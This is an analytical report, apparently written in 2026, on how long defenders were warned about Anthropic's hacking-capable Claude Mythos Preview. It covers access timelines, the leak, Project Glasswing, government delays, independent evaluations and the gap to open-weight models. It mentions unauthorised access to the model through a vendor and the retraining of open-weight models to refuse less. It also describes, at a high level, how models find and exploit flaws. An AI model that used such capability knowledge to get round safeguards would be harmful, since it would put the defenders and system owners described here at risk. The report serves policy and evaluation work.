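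But these results don't prove him wrong. He predicted a "substantial risk" that models would have the ability if developers failed to add safeguards, not that someone would use it. The major developers did add safeguards, so we would learn little from an absence of attacks about what unprotected models could do. Whether anyone attempts an attack also depends on people's intentions, and Anthropic acknowledged that governments know more about those than AI companies do. In its 2025 account, the company described the danger as unlikely but potentially very severe, and said its staff disagreed about how large it was.

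Safeguards are also harder to maintain on open-weight models. In 2023 Anthropic expected attackers to adapt such models once they became capable enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests. But someone who downloads the model can train it to refuse less.

Amodei's warning rested partly on access that outsiders lacked. In 2023 Anthropic's experts could question a model without its usual monitoring, and in 2025 the company could remove a model's safeguards before measuring how much it helped people. Outsiders showed that models had outperformed virologists without needing either kind of access. The laboratory trial needed models without safety filters, but the researchers who ran it had not built those models. For this danger, a developer could have given outsiders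 most of the special access without their having to train a frontier model.

For nuclear weapons, the government has the more important secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, not Anthropic, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risk. To protect classified information, it gives the company only general results and guidance. A developer can therefore know less than an outside tester about how dangerous its own model is.

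## February to June 2026: who was told about Claude Mythos Preview, and when

A warning about hacking is easier to act on than one about biological weapons, because a defender who learns of a software flaw can fix it. By early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find such flaws and write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to attack a system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could do this on its own for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

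Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. The table shows who received a briefing, who got access to the model, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | Recipient | Briefing, access or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's own staff | Access to an early version |
| Before 7 April | Under 42 | Some companies, unnamed government organisations, METR and Epoch AI | Access |
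| 26 March | 30 | The public | Neither (Fortune reports a leaked draft) |
| By 29 March | 33 or fewer | Unnamed senior US officials | Briefing |
| By 7 April | 42 or fewer | CISA and the Commerce Department, including CAISI | Briefing |
| 7 April | 42 | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | Access |
| By 19 April | 54 or fewer | The National Security Agency (NSA), and British agencies through UK AISI | Access |
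| 23 April | 58 | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | Classified briefing |
| By late April | About 60 or fewer | CAISI | Access, reportedly |
| 7 and 8 May | 72 and 73 | Federal chief information officers | Briefing |
| Mid-May | About 80 | Members of the House committee | Briefing |
| 1 June | 97 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Access reported as agreed |
| 2 June | 98 | About 150 more organisations | Access, once they meet Anthropic's security requirements |
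| About 10 June | About 106 | CISA | Access |

Several of these dates are only the latest possible ones. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported Anthropic's statement that it had briefed CISA and CAISI before the launch. Neither article gives the date of the first briefing, so CISA could have heard as early as the first week or as late as the sixth.

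It is also unclear when Anthropic itself learned that Mythos was so good at hacking. The system card doesn't give a date, but Anthropic had reached that conclusion by 26 March, because it was in the leaked draft. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to keep it from damaging Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before.

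### The leak

The public first heard of the model through a mistake. Anthropic's blog software makes uploaded files public by default, and the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished items publicly searchable. On 26 March, Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described one of these items, a draft announcement of Claude Mythos.

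The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and said Anthropic would therefore give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error and blocked access to the files. It confirmed to Fortune that early customers were testing a model it considered a "step change", with advances in areas including cybersecurity, but its statement did not repeat the draft's warning.

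Three days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios did not name the officials, so someone running a hospital or a water company could learn from the report that the government had been warned, but not which agency to ask.

Without the leak, the public would probably have learned of Mythos on 7 April, 12 days later than it did, assuming the leak didn't change Anthropic's schedule. The leaked draft was already laid out as a web page with a publication date, so Anthropic was evidently planning an announcement, but Fortune did not report the date. Axios had its own sources among officials and AI companies and might have published its story on 29 March anyway, in which case the leak brought the news forward by only three days. But the Axios story also quoted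 the leaked draft, and without the draft the reporters might have had too little to publish.

No routine public document would have revealed the model sooner. Anthropic's latest risk report covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best, and the summaries of internal use that California requires go confidentially to a state office.

The 12 days were of some use to any company that used them to ask for access or bring forward its repairs. But the draft listed no flaws that anyone could fix, and potential thieves could learn from it that there was a valuable model to steal. The more important effect was probably on accountability, because from 26 March journalists and legislators knew enough to ask whom Anthropic had told.

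### Project Glasswing and its critics

Anthropic announced the model with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

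Many partners had received the model several weeks earlier, so some companies probably started using it nearly three months before CISA did. Anthropic said Mythos had by then found thousands of serious flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

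For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written those exact words by 7 April. This neatly addresses a problem that warnings have had since GPT-2, because it creates dated evidence without helping attackers. However, readers can't judge how serious a flaw is until Anthropic releases the details.

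Anthropic restricted access mainly because the skill that helps defenders find flaws would also help attackers exploit them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangers, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. A head start would let defenders repair some of the flaws before then. Anthropic also said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company still lacked those safeguards and believed that every other developer did too.

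Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to restrict the model. The leaked draft said that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so another company with the same policy could have sold the model. A promise to follow the policy would therefore not have guaranteed defenders any warning time.

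Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary". He thought that in about six months open-weight models would match the leading models at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then use them without leaving traces for the police. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out the drawback that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project.

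Other critics thought that the selective launch made the model seem more dangerous than it was. *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis in The Star, argues that Anthropic's framing and its decision to invite only a few firms made the threat seem greater and raised the company's stature. Whether the fears were overstated depends partly on what outsiders found when they tested the model and tried to match its results with other models.

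The restriction also failed on its first day, 7 April, when a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic later said it had cut off the group's access, which had come through an outside vendor's systems. There is no public evidence that the group attacked anyone, but it could use the model about two months before CISA could.

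### A briefing and a working model

An agency that has only been briefed knows that attackers will soon find flaws faster, and it can advise people to prepare, but it doesn't know which flaws they will find. An agency with access to the model can search its own software and data for weaknesses, see which ones an attacker could combine to move through its network, and repair them. It can also check the developer's account by measuring how often the model raises false alarms or fails against a well-defended system.

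Anthropic wrote in its first Glasswing update that it had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. These are the model's estimates, which people still have to confirm. An agency that had only heard about the model would not have this list of possible flaws.

California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued a public bulletin on Mythos on 28 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) cites only public sources (Anthropic's published account, two security firms and Reuters) and misdates the launch to 14 April. It warns that agencies may have less time to patch, and recommends measures including multi-factor authentication, changing default passwords and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move around easily. The advice was sound, but a security officer could have given nearly all of it before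 Mythos existed.

The centre belongs to the same Office of Emergency Services that receives companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The office may have received information about Mythos that the bulletin left out, because the law limits access to those summaries and the bulletin was public. But three weeks after the launch, the bulletin gave the public bodies that relied on it little beyond what they could have read in the news.

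Using a model can also persuade people in a way that a description may not. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on 23 April. Around the same time, committee members saw a demonstration of jailbroken models. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" after briefly typing in questions, and members said the session made regulation feel more urgent. Those models were already easy to get, and the demonstration taught members little about Mythos, but it shows why an official who has used a model may act sooner than one who has only heard a presentation.

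### Why CISA waited

Security teams at American banks, power plants and other infrastructure look to CISA for advice on what to fix first. The agency had received a briefing by 7 April but didn't get access to the model until about 64 days after that date. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported in mid-June that access had come about a week earlier, so the count could be off by a few days. If rivals needed only six months, Graham's shortest estimate, CISA spent about a third of that time without the model.

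Anthropic bears some responsibility because it drew up the first list of participants, which didn't include CISA. But the company told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, and it was unclear whether officials had accepted. Two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the NSA was using the model by 19 April, so Anthropic could evidently give an American agency access quickly when both sides wanted it.

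The government had made it harder for its own agencies to get Mythos. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". President Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. A judge had blocked the label while the case continued, but a civilian agency that wanted Mythos in April would still have been asking for a product the president had told the government to stop using. The dispute did not make access impossible, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model anyway.

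CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the agency's lack of access. Its acting director told lawmakers that CISA's resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed the agency down, but an understaffed agency would have more difficulty negotiating for a new tool and acting on the findings.

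The White House handled much of the negotiation. Dario Amodei met the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 17 April. Sources expected the next steps to be about how departments other than the Pentagon would use Mythos. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. Officials were also drafting an executive order that would have given security agencies access to the most advanced models. Trump postponed it because he feared it would hold back innovation, and signed a weaker version on 2 June. CISA got Mythos about eight days later, although no published account links the two.

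Nobody has said publicly who first asked for CISA's access or who delayed it, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the 64 days was due to Anthropic and how much to the government. Most of the known obstacles were on the government's side. The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic offered the model to CISA itself or only to the government in general.

The delay continued after access was granted. Anthropic briefed federal chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, about defending their systems against such models. Around mid-June, according to Defense One, the White House had still not told CISA clearly how to use the model. Technology chiefs at federal agencies had privately complained of too little guidance on using Mythos to look for flaws, and some were still waiting for instructions.

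### The White House and the next group of companies

Infrastructure companies faced a different obstacle. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. According to The Next Web, officials worried that more users would mean more chances of misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names the White House adviser David Sacks among the doubters.

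The intrusion on launch day made the security worry more reasonable. Anthropic disputed the other objection, about computing power, telling Axios, "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Outsiders could not judge who was right, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they have.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In April, the White House had opposed adding roughly half that many. Anthropic said the announcement followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the government and others. The new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, which had been poorly represented in the first group.

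These companies had waited 56 days since the announcement. Anthropic's decision to start with a small group explains at least some of the first 22 days, which passed before any report of White House opposition. The government shared responsibility for the delay in the 34 days after the report. Officials may have objected privately before then, which would make them responsible for more of the delay. Some companies waited longer because each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

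### Europe's complaints

By 11 May, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that lawmakers were angry. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms" and objected that Washington might be deciding which models Europeans could see. European banks were worried because they rely on ageing, closely connected software and because large American banks already had the model. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, said that choosing recipients in this way created a bottleneck that threatened Europe's control over its own technology.

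Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might be giving access only to the best outside testers to reduce leaks and bureaucracy. UK AISI had a record of testing models, whereas the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This could explain how Anthropic chose testers, but it is a weaker reason to keep the model from a bank or a cybersecurity agency that wants to search its own systems.

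American opposition may explain part of the delay, but it can't explain all of it. OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model to EU authorities and businesses in May, so the US government was not stopping every company from sharing such models with Europe. The Commission had also not yet used its power under the EU AI Act to classify particular models as posing systemic risk.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing, making it the first EU body to get access, 55 days after the announcement. Anthropic had told the Commission only that weekend. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models.

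### Senator Warner's account of the classified tests

As with nuclear risk, a government that tests a model on classified systems can learn things the developer could not learn alone. These tests are also very hard for anyone else to check. The NSA has not published its results from Mythos, and the public account of them changed as people repeated it.

| Who | What they claimed |
|---|---|
| General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA, speaking privately to Senator Mark Warner | No public record |
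| Warner, at a Senate hearing on 11 June | It took Mythos only hours to break into "almost all" of the classified systems |
| The Economist | Quoted Warner accurately, without caveats |
| Social media users | The NSA had confirmed a breach |
| An unnamed US official, to the Associated Press later in June | Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time |

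Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he was in a position to hear the results. He was also arguing for compulsory tests before release, and a dramatic result helped his case. The official's account, in an Associated Press report that The Siasat Daily carried, is more limited. It describes finding flaws, which comes before breaking in, and "certain vulnerabilities" in highly secure systems could mean far fewer systems than "almost all".

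The two accounts could both be true, because the official did not deny that Mythos broke into systems later, or that testers did so using the flaws it found. The official, who spoke anonymously, may also have wanted to play down weaknesses in secret networks. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic would comment, and neither account gives the number of systems, the access the testers started with, or the other tools they used.

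Those details could change what the claim means. Suppose the NSA tested ten classified systems, gave Mythos an ordinary employee's login on each, and Mythos found a way to take control of nine. Someone could honestly report that it had broken into almost all the systems tested. If a listener repeated this without the word "tested", the claim would seem to cover all the classified systems in the country, and without the logins, it would also sound like an attack from outside. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* makes the broader claim in its headline, but its text refers to systems on which the NSA had tried the model.

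Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read Warner's words literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. By then, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media users had described an internal exercise, in which the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses, as an attack on the agency. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news, told Straight Arrow that corrections like Joshi's often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim.

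## April to July 2026: how far ahead of outsiders the developer was

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, only the Glasswing partners and a few outside testers could use it. Everyone else had to take the company's word for a claim that also made its product look unrivalled. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The expert wanted to know under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws and how much people had helped it.

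According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Some people who took the warning seriously were also unsure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that the model's cyber capabilities had been overstated at 50%, in response to complaints that his video about the model had been alarmist.

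A security chief who can't test a model has no good way to tell a real danger from a sales pitch, since the company might restrict access and publish alarming examples in either case. But outsiders could try to reproduce Anthropic's published findings with models they already had, and institutes with access could test Mythos itself. Both kinds of test also help measure Anthropic's lead.

### Looking for the same flaws with cheaper models

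The best-known attempt at reproduction came from AISLE, a Prague company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. AISLE had a commercial interest in showing that defenders didn't need Mythos, but it published its prompts and the models' answers so others could check them.

One of the flaws Anthropic showcased was a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take complete control of any machine running a common file-sharing service. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models only the function that contained the flaw, with some context about what the function handles, and asking them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the fragments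 of text that a model reads and writes.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find because doing so requires working out what happens when a number grows too large to store and wraps around. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem. Another reconstructed part of it, and one classified the code as secure.

Fort also asked how the models would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Mythos had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of attack code through an opening of about 304 bytes, and did so by splitting the code across 15 requests. None of the other models proposed this. Several proposed different solutions, but Fort didn't run them, and he says his tests don't show that open-weight models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

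Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by choosing the function they would examine. FreeBSD's core has about 7.5 million lines of code, and most of the search is finding the few dozen to read.

The models also raised false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported the flaw in the repaired code, Fort gave six models the repaired function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. In a real search, if a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions will produce about 500 false alarms, and someone has to check them all.

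Fort's reply was to build a simple scanner that searches a whole program without being told where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing, then looks for flaws with that briefing in hand, and then reviews its own findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. As Fort, in *System Over Model*, reports, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs when the scanner gave them the full 1,653-line file. They reported it in the repaired file only once in 18. (That count leaves out any other false alarms the models raised about the same file.)

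He then scanned all of FreeBSD's core, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from stronger coding assistants, and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The weekend's scans and tests cost less than $100 in total. This answers much of the objection about searching, but in a real scan, people would have noticed the showcased flaw only if it ranked near the top of those hundreds. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

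A few days later Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, published a less favourable result in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models and two were Chinese models that Semgrep counted as open-source. Each model tried each file eight times. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer, and in only three did a model name the right function first and explain part of how the flaw worked.

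The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained an essential part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, though neither worked out the full overflow. On the OpenBSD function, Opus was completely right in one of eight runs. Semgrep argued that AISLE's first test had succeeded reliably because its prompts described how the flaws worked.

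Semgrep's result doesn't refute Fort's second test, because Semgrep used a plain prompt, while Fort's scanner used several stages and prompts tuned for this type of bug. Semgrep also left out GPT-OSS-120b, one of Fort's most reliable models, and found that models did better when ordinary software first picked out suspicious code. The Decoder describes a third test, by the firm Vidoc Security, in which Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs when it worked through a coding agent. The same model had missed the flaw in all eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test.

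An outsider's ability to find these flaws depended heavily on elicitation. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and at first both seemed to have missed the flaw. A defender who stopped after one scan might have concluded that the code was safe.

All these teams also knew that there was a flaw to find, so flaws that nobody had announced are better evidence. On 7 April, the day of the Mythos launch, the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published a set of fixes and credited Anthropic with finding one of the flaws. According to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE had reported that flaw and written a fix 63 days earlier. If he is counting back from the announcement, AISLE reported it on 3 February, three weeks before Anthropic's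 staff began using Mythos, so the developer had no lead on that flaw.

### What Mythos could do that other models could not

Unlike most of the people arguing about Mythos, UK AISI had access to the model and had been testing other models for hacking ability since 2023. The main test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

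Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. On a separate set of short hacking challenges, it solved 73% of the expert-level ones, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

UK AISI noted that the simulated network had no defenders and few security tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

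In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and explained much of the disagreement. Critics such as Fort had mostly tested whether other models could find flaws, but Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). At the earlier rate of progress, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026.

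People comparing scores were sometimes talking about different versions of Mythos. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing gave partners free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. When someone ran Mythos on curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, only one of the five problems it reported was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. Curl's lead maintainer called the hype "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already searched the code for flaws, so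 the result shows that those tools were good, but it is a poor test of whether Mythos was much better.

Users did notice practical differences. One said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models, which needed detailed instructions. Cisco's security chief said Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Both differences matter for misuse as well as defence. AISLE's experts could get good results from a cheap model because they knew how to build a scanner around it, but someone without their skills would gain more from a model that needs less help.

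The independent tests therefore made the warning more precise. Sceptics could still reasonably doubt that Mythos was far better at finding flaws, but they had much less reason to dismiss its skill at attacking systems as marketing. Companies with poorly defended networks could also see from UK AISI's report that the warning applied to them. They could not have known this from a statement that the model was too dangerous to release.

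### Weeks ahead of a rival, months ahead of open-weight models

Anthropic did not lead other frontier developers for long. As Fort points out, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos in its hacking tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, dates both models' jumps in ability to April. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos on 24 February, and the company knew how good it was at hacking by 26 March. Counting to the end of April, its lead in the kind of hacking UK AISI tested was therefore at most about 65 days, and could have been 35 or fewer. Anthropic probably stayed ahead for longer at writing exploits, where Epoch still rated Mythos well above GPT-5.5 in June.

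OpenAI could catch up quickly because it was already training models of similar size with similar resources. It didn't have to wait for Anthropic's announcement or learn how Anthropic had made Mythos. Developers of open-weight models usually have less computing power and worse data. They also seem to rely partly on distillation, which is harder when only a few dozen organisations have access to the model they want to imitate.

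UK AISI measured the second gap by matching each open-weight model with the closed models that scored about the same and comparing their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and on several simulated networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

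UK AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without a developer's monitoring and safeguards. In the institute's tests, the open-weight models almost never refused. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

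However, these comparisons were with closed models that predated Mythos. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight developers would repeat the April jumps. Sivesind (2026) had claimed in *Alert* on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had "matched" Mythos at finding bugs. If so, it did so only on a narrow set of tasks. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, half as far as Mythos. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

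### What inside access is worth

A developer might learn about more than hacking before outsiders do. Buck and Anders try to put a single number on everything useful that staff at a frontier company know and outsiders don't. Buck Shlegeris, who made the estimate, imagines choosing between a job with full access to one company's private information and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He estimates that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5.

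He reached it by judgement, after considering three areas. He thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety work, such as knowing how companies train a model's character and what problems come up. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second, because companies now release most models soon after testing them. By his count, even with Mythos, Anthropic published test results about a month after it began using the model internally. He ranks technical methods last. There have been important secrets, including o1's, but few that both affected safety and stayed hidden for long.

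The company employees he asked gave a similar median figure, though he had not done a proper survey. He hears a lot of industry gossip and talks to staff at these companies all the time. An official or a hospital's security manager without those sources would presumably gain much more from inside access than he would.

One commenter on the post objected that insiders learn a great deal from running their own experiments, which a crystal ball wouldn't allow. Another wrote that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before knowing whether it will succeed, so insiders hear about possible directions long before there is a result to announce. The same commenter believed that companies had kept many trade secrets, and found this hard to reconcile with Shlegeris's view that open-weight models are close behind. A third thought open-weight models were further behind than their scores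 suggest, because their developers do less to keep test questions out of the training data. On the other side, one commenter suggested that employees may overrate their own company's secrets and ignore good research elsewhere.

Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink as long as competition forces companies to release models quickly. It could then grow a lot if one company pulled so far ahead that it could keep its customers without releasing its best model. Companies might also sell finished applications that reveal little about the model inside. And if progress sped up, a two-month head start would cover much more progress than it does today.

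His 2.5 months and UK AISI's four to seven are answers to different questions, as are most of the other published figures.

| Estimate | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| No clear lead | Fort | Mythos and cheap models at recognising two flaws, when someone has picked out the code |
| At most about 65 days | Dates from Anthropic and UK AISI | Anthropic's first use of Mythos and GPT-5.5's similar results in network attacks |
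| About 7 months | Epoch AI | Mythos and the earlier trend, mostly in writing exploits |
| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models with similar hacking scores |
| 2.5 months | Buck and Anders | All the useful private information at one company and what a well-connected outsider knows |

None of these is a direct measurement of warning time, which also depends on when each defender was told.

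### How much of the time defenders lost

The share of the available time that CISA lost by waiting 64 days for access to Mythos depends on the estimate of how soon an open-weight equivalent would appear. If the equivalent had appeared four months after the launch, on 7 August, the wait would have used up 52% of the 122 days and left CISA 58 days to search federal systems and repair what it found. If it had appeared after seven months, on 7 November, the wait would have used up 30% of the 214 days.

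The calculation assumes that attackers could not get similar help sooner by evading the safeguards on a closed model such as GPT-5.5. If some could, CISA had less time than calculated.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the first open-weight model to come close. Moonshot planned to publish its parameters by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That is not clearly different from Mythos's three in ten, since a model with a 30% success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos, and by then the best American models were averaging 28.5.

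The difference was much larger in writing exploits. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running its own code on the target, which the strongest closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 never did. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that the best closed models were more reliable over long operations, although Kimi K3 could solve a type of task that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

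According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so the company would hold back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That gives defenders very little time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those were the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos.

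By November the gap to some restricted models looked smaller. The testing company Vals built two simulated attacks on company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed 81%. In the harder simulation, which required breaking into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

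These results don't establish that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos existed by the start of December, almost eight months after the launch. DeepSeek may have matched Mythos at moving through a weakly defended network, but Vals's reported results don't include Mythos. None of these tests shows an open-weight model matching Mythos at writing exploits, where Mythos stood out most.

Epoch's figure suggests that open-weight developers might take longer than seven months to match Mythos. If Mythos arrived seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight developers follow the same trend four to seven months behind, they would reach its level between March and June 2027. CISA's wait would then have been only 15% to 19% of the time they took to catch up. This rough calculation would overestimate that time if developers can catch up faster once someone else has shown that an ability is possible.

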